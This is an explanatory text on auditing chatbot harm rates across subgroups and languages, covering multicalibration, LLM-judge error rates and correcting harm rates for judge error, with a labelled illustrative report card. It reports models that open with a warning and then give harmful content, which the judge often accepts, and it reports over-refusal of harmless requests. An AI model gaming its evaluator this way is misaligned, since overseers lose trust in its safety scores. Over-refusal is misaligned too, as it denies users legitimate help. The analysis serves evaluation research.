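A chatbot can have the same harm rate for every listed group and still be less safe for some combinations of those groups. Suppose half of its users are women and half are men, half write in Spanish and half in English, and the four combinations are equally common. If 10% of conversations cause harm for women who write in Spanish and for men who write in English, and none do for anyone else, the harm rate is 5% for each gender and each language.

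Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu studied this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* in 2018. Their form of subgroup auditing starts from a family of rules, such as every combination of recorded traits, and looks for a rule that picks out a badly treated group. Applied to harm rates, their condition is that every group $g$ in the family satisfies

$$\Pr(x\in g)\;\lvert H_g-H\rvert\le\gamma$$

where $H_g$ is the group's harm rate, $H$ is the overall rate and $\gamma$ is a chosen tolerance.

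The formula includes the group's share of users because nobody can measure a tiny group precisely. This makes the guarantee weak for the smallest groups. With a tolerance of 0.001, the harm rate of a group with 1% of users may differ from the overall rate by up to ten percentage points, and a group with 0.07% of users passes whatever its harm rate.

The number of possible groups also grows quickly with the number of traits. With 20 yes-or-no traits, a rule can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, groups. Testing them all only moderately increases the number of requests needed per group. Under the simple correction for multiple tests, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 2% would take about 4,300 requests per group for each model, though few of these groups would have that many.

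Computation is the harder limit. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly served group is as hard as finding a rule that predicts the outcome slightly better than chance when no rule fits perfectly. Computer scientists know of no efficient method that always succeeds at this, even for fairly simple families of rules, and have strong evidence that none exists. In practice, auditors train an ordinary classifier to predict which conversations end in harm. The developer can use fresh data to confirm any group found this way, but a badly served group may still exist even if the audit finds none.

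*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap to compute lower bounds on disparities that hold for all the subgroups in a chosen family at once. An auditor can therefore search and draw conclusions from the same data, deciding which groups to report after seeing the results. A rescaled version gives usable bounds for a wider range of group sizes, but looser bounds for the largest groups.

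Multicalibration asks for accurate predictions of risk in every group of a family. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced it in 2018. Let $y$ be 1 if a conversation leads to harm and 0 otherwise, and let $f(x)$ be the predicted risk. Apart from a small exempt share of each group, the condition for every group $S$ and every predicted value $v$ is

$$\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-f(x)\mid x\in S,\;f(x)=v\,]\,\big\rvert\le a$$

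where $a$ is the permitted error. Among conversations from older Latvian speakers that the predictor rates at 5% risk, for example, about 5% should really lead to harm.

The training algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the average error exceeds $a$, shifts those predictions by the error, and repeats. If the affected conversations make up a share $s$ of the data, each shift lowers the mean squared error by at least $sa^2$. That squared error starts at no more than 1, so the algorithm makes at most $1/(sa^2)$ shifts, or 40,000 when $s=1\%$ and $a=0.05$. Each shift needs another search for such a group and value, which is as hard as subgroup auditing.

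A multicalibrated predictor estimates where the harm falls but does not itself make a chatbot safer. The developer could use it to choose groups for training or to send risky conversations to a more cautious model. Like Lahoti and colleagues' adversary, both methods miss groups that no rule can pick out from the available data. Finding no disparity in an audit may therefore mean that there is none, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small, as *KAISEN* (2026) notes.

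### Errors of the automated judge

Developers usually use a language model to judge thousands of answers, and it may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that many used a single judge and relied on it too heavily.

Government AI safety institutes compared an automated judge with human reviewers in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or fewer in four other languages. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. In a comparison of training methods, the judge may therefore rate a model that has learned to add warnings as safer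 than it is.

Other measurements of how often AI judges agree with people vary widely. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 91% to 96% of answers in each of ten languages, mostly widely spoken European ones. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), the safety model Qwen Guard matched human labels on all 50 answers in Korean but only 70% of those in Swahili. With so few answers, its true accuracy in Swahili could be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The reviewers also read Korean translations, which may account for some of the disagreement. For AI agents that carry out tasks, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that judges disagreed with people 15% to 41% of the time and were more lenient.

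Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter. If 2% of answers are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 98% of the time and misses all the harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a similar effect when they gave judges the same answers in six languages. On advice in fields such as finance, the Command A model gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time. But it scored only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict.

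Measuring missed harm and false alarms separately is more useful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* measured missed harm on hateful statements without slurs, and false alarms on harmless statements that resemble hate. Two of the paper's three authors work for a company that sells safety detection. The table gives the percentages for two open safety models.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
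|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6 | 26.2 | 0.7 | 60.7 |
| German | 15.9 | 31.0 | 5.5 | 65.4 |
| Arabic | 63.4 | 28.7 | 15.9 | 69.0 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1 | 19.9 | 40.0 | 56.7 |

Both models had their lowest false-alarm rate in Hindi, so a developer who checked only false alarms would conclude that they worked best for Hindi speakers. The models were built to classify requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so their error rates may be lower when they are used on a chatbot.

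Dialect can bias a judge as well. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic than speakers of standard English. Instructions may not correct a judge's bias. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly applied their default definition of safety even when told to use a different one. This is a problem for groups such as people in debt, for whom advice that is safe for most users can be dangerous.

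If human reviewers label a sample of answers, the developer can correct the measured rate. Let $s$ now be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is $m=Hs+(1-H)f$, so the true rate is

$$H=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for correcting measured harm rates for the judge's errors. Suppose the true harm rate is 5% in both English and Swahili, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in each language. If it catches 90% of harmful answers in English but only 50% in Swahili, the measured rates are 5.45% and 3.45%, so Swahili looks safer. The formula recovers the true 5% for both languages only if it uses the judge's error rates for each language. Using the English error rates for Swahili would give an estimate of 2.8%.

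The developer also has to repeat the check for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and corrected both scores with error rates measured on only one of the models. The corrected scores ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Measuring error rates reliably also takes many labels. If 5% of answers are harmful, 1,000 labelled answers include only about 50 harmful ones, and an estimate that the judge catches 75% of them has a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

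Human labels are also imperfect, especially in borderline cases. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), agreement between GPT-4o and human reviewers averaged 0.63 across 12 South Asian languages on a scale corrected for chance, close to the reviewers' agreement with each other, which was 0.67. In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual reviewers matched the dataset's label for deliberately difficult answers only 72.6% of the time. The developer should have several people label each answer and report how often they disagreed.

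### A report card with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer claims that worst-group training made a chatbot safer for Latvian speakers, its worst-served group. The test used 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests in English, and 1,000 of each kind in both Swahili and Latvian. The four models cost the same to train, and repeated training runs gave nearly identical results. The results are percentages.

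| Measure and language (share of requests) | Average training | Worst-group objective | Balanced sampling | Extra Latvian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance: English (90%) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Harmful compliance: Swahili (9%) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful compliance: Latvian (1%) | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Harmful compliance: all requests | 1.34 | 1.77 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
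| Over-refusal: English | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Over-refusal: Swahili | 6.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Over-refusal: Latvian | 7.0 | 19.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Over-refusal: all requests | 3.31 | 4.78 | 3.42 | 3.32 |
| Latvian harmful compliance, corrected for judge error | 8.9 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

Measured harmful compliance in Latvian fell by 3.0 points under the worst-group objective. The interval for that fall, widened to cover all three languages jointly, is 0.4 to 5.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is unclear whether compliance in Swahili fell or rose, because its interval runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 1.1.

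The rest of the table undermines the claim. The model now refuses 19% of Latvian speakers' harmless requests, up from 7%. English speakers are worse off on both measures. Per million harmful requests, the model complies with 300 fewer in Latvian and 810 fewer in Swahili, but with 5,400 more in English.

The last row uses a check by Latvian-speaking reviewers, who found that the judge caught 90% of harmful answers from the other three models but only 75% from the worst-group model, whose harmful answers often began with a warning. The judge raised no false alarms. Even if these estimates are exact, the corrected fall in harmful compliance is 2.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.4 to a rise of 0.9, so the test no longer establishes that there was a fall.

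Balanced sampling and extra Latvian data had lower corrected rates and far fewer refusals than the worst-group objective. Extra Latvian data reduced harmful compliance in Latvian by 3.8 points compared with average training. The interval for that reduction, widened to account for all nine comparisons between the three alternatives and average training, runs from 0.4 to 7.1 points and so excludes zero. The developer should release the model trained with extra Latvian data and withdraw the claim about the worst-group objective.
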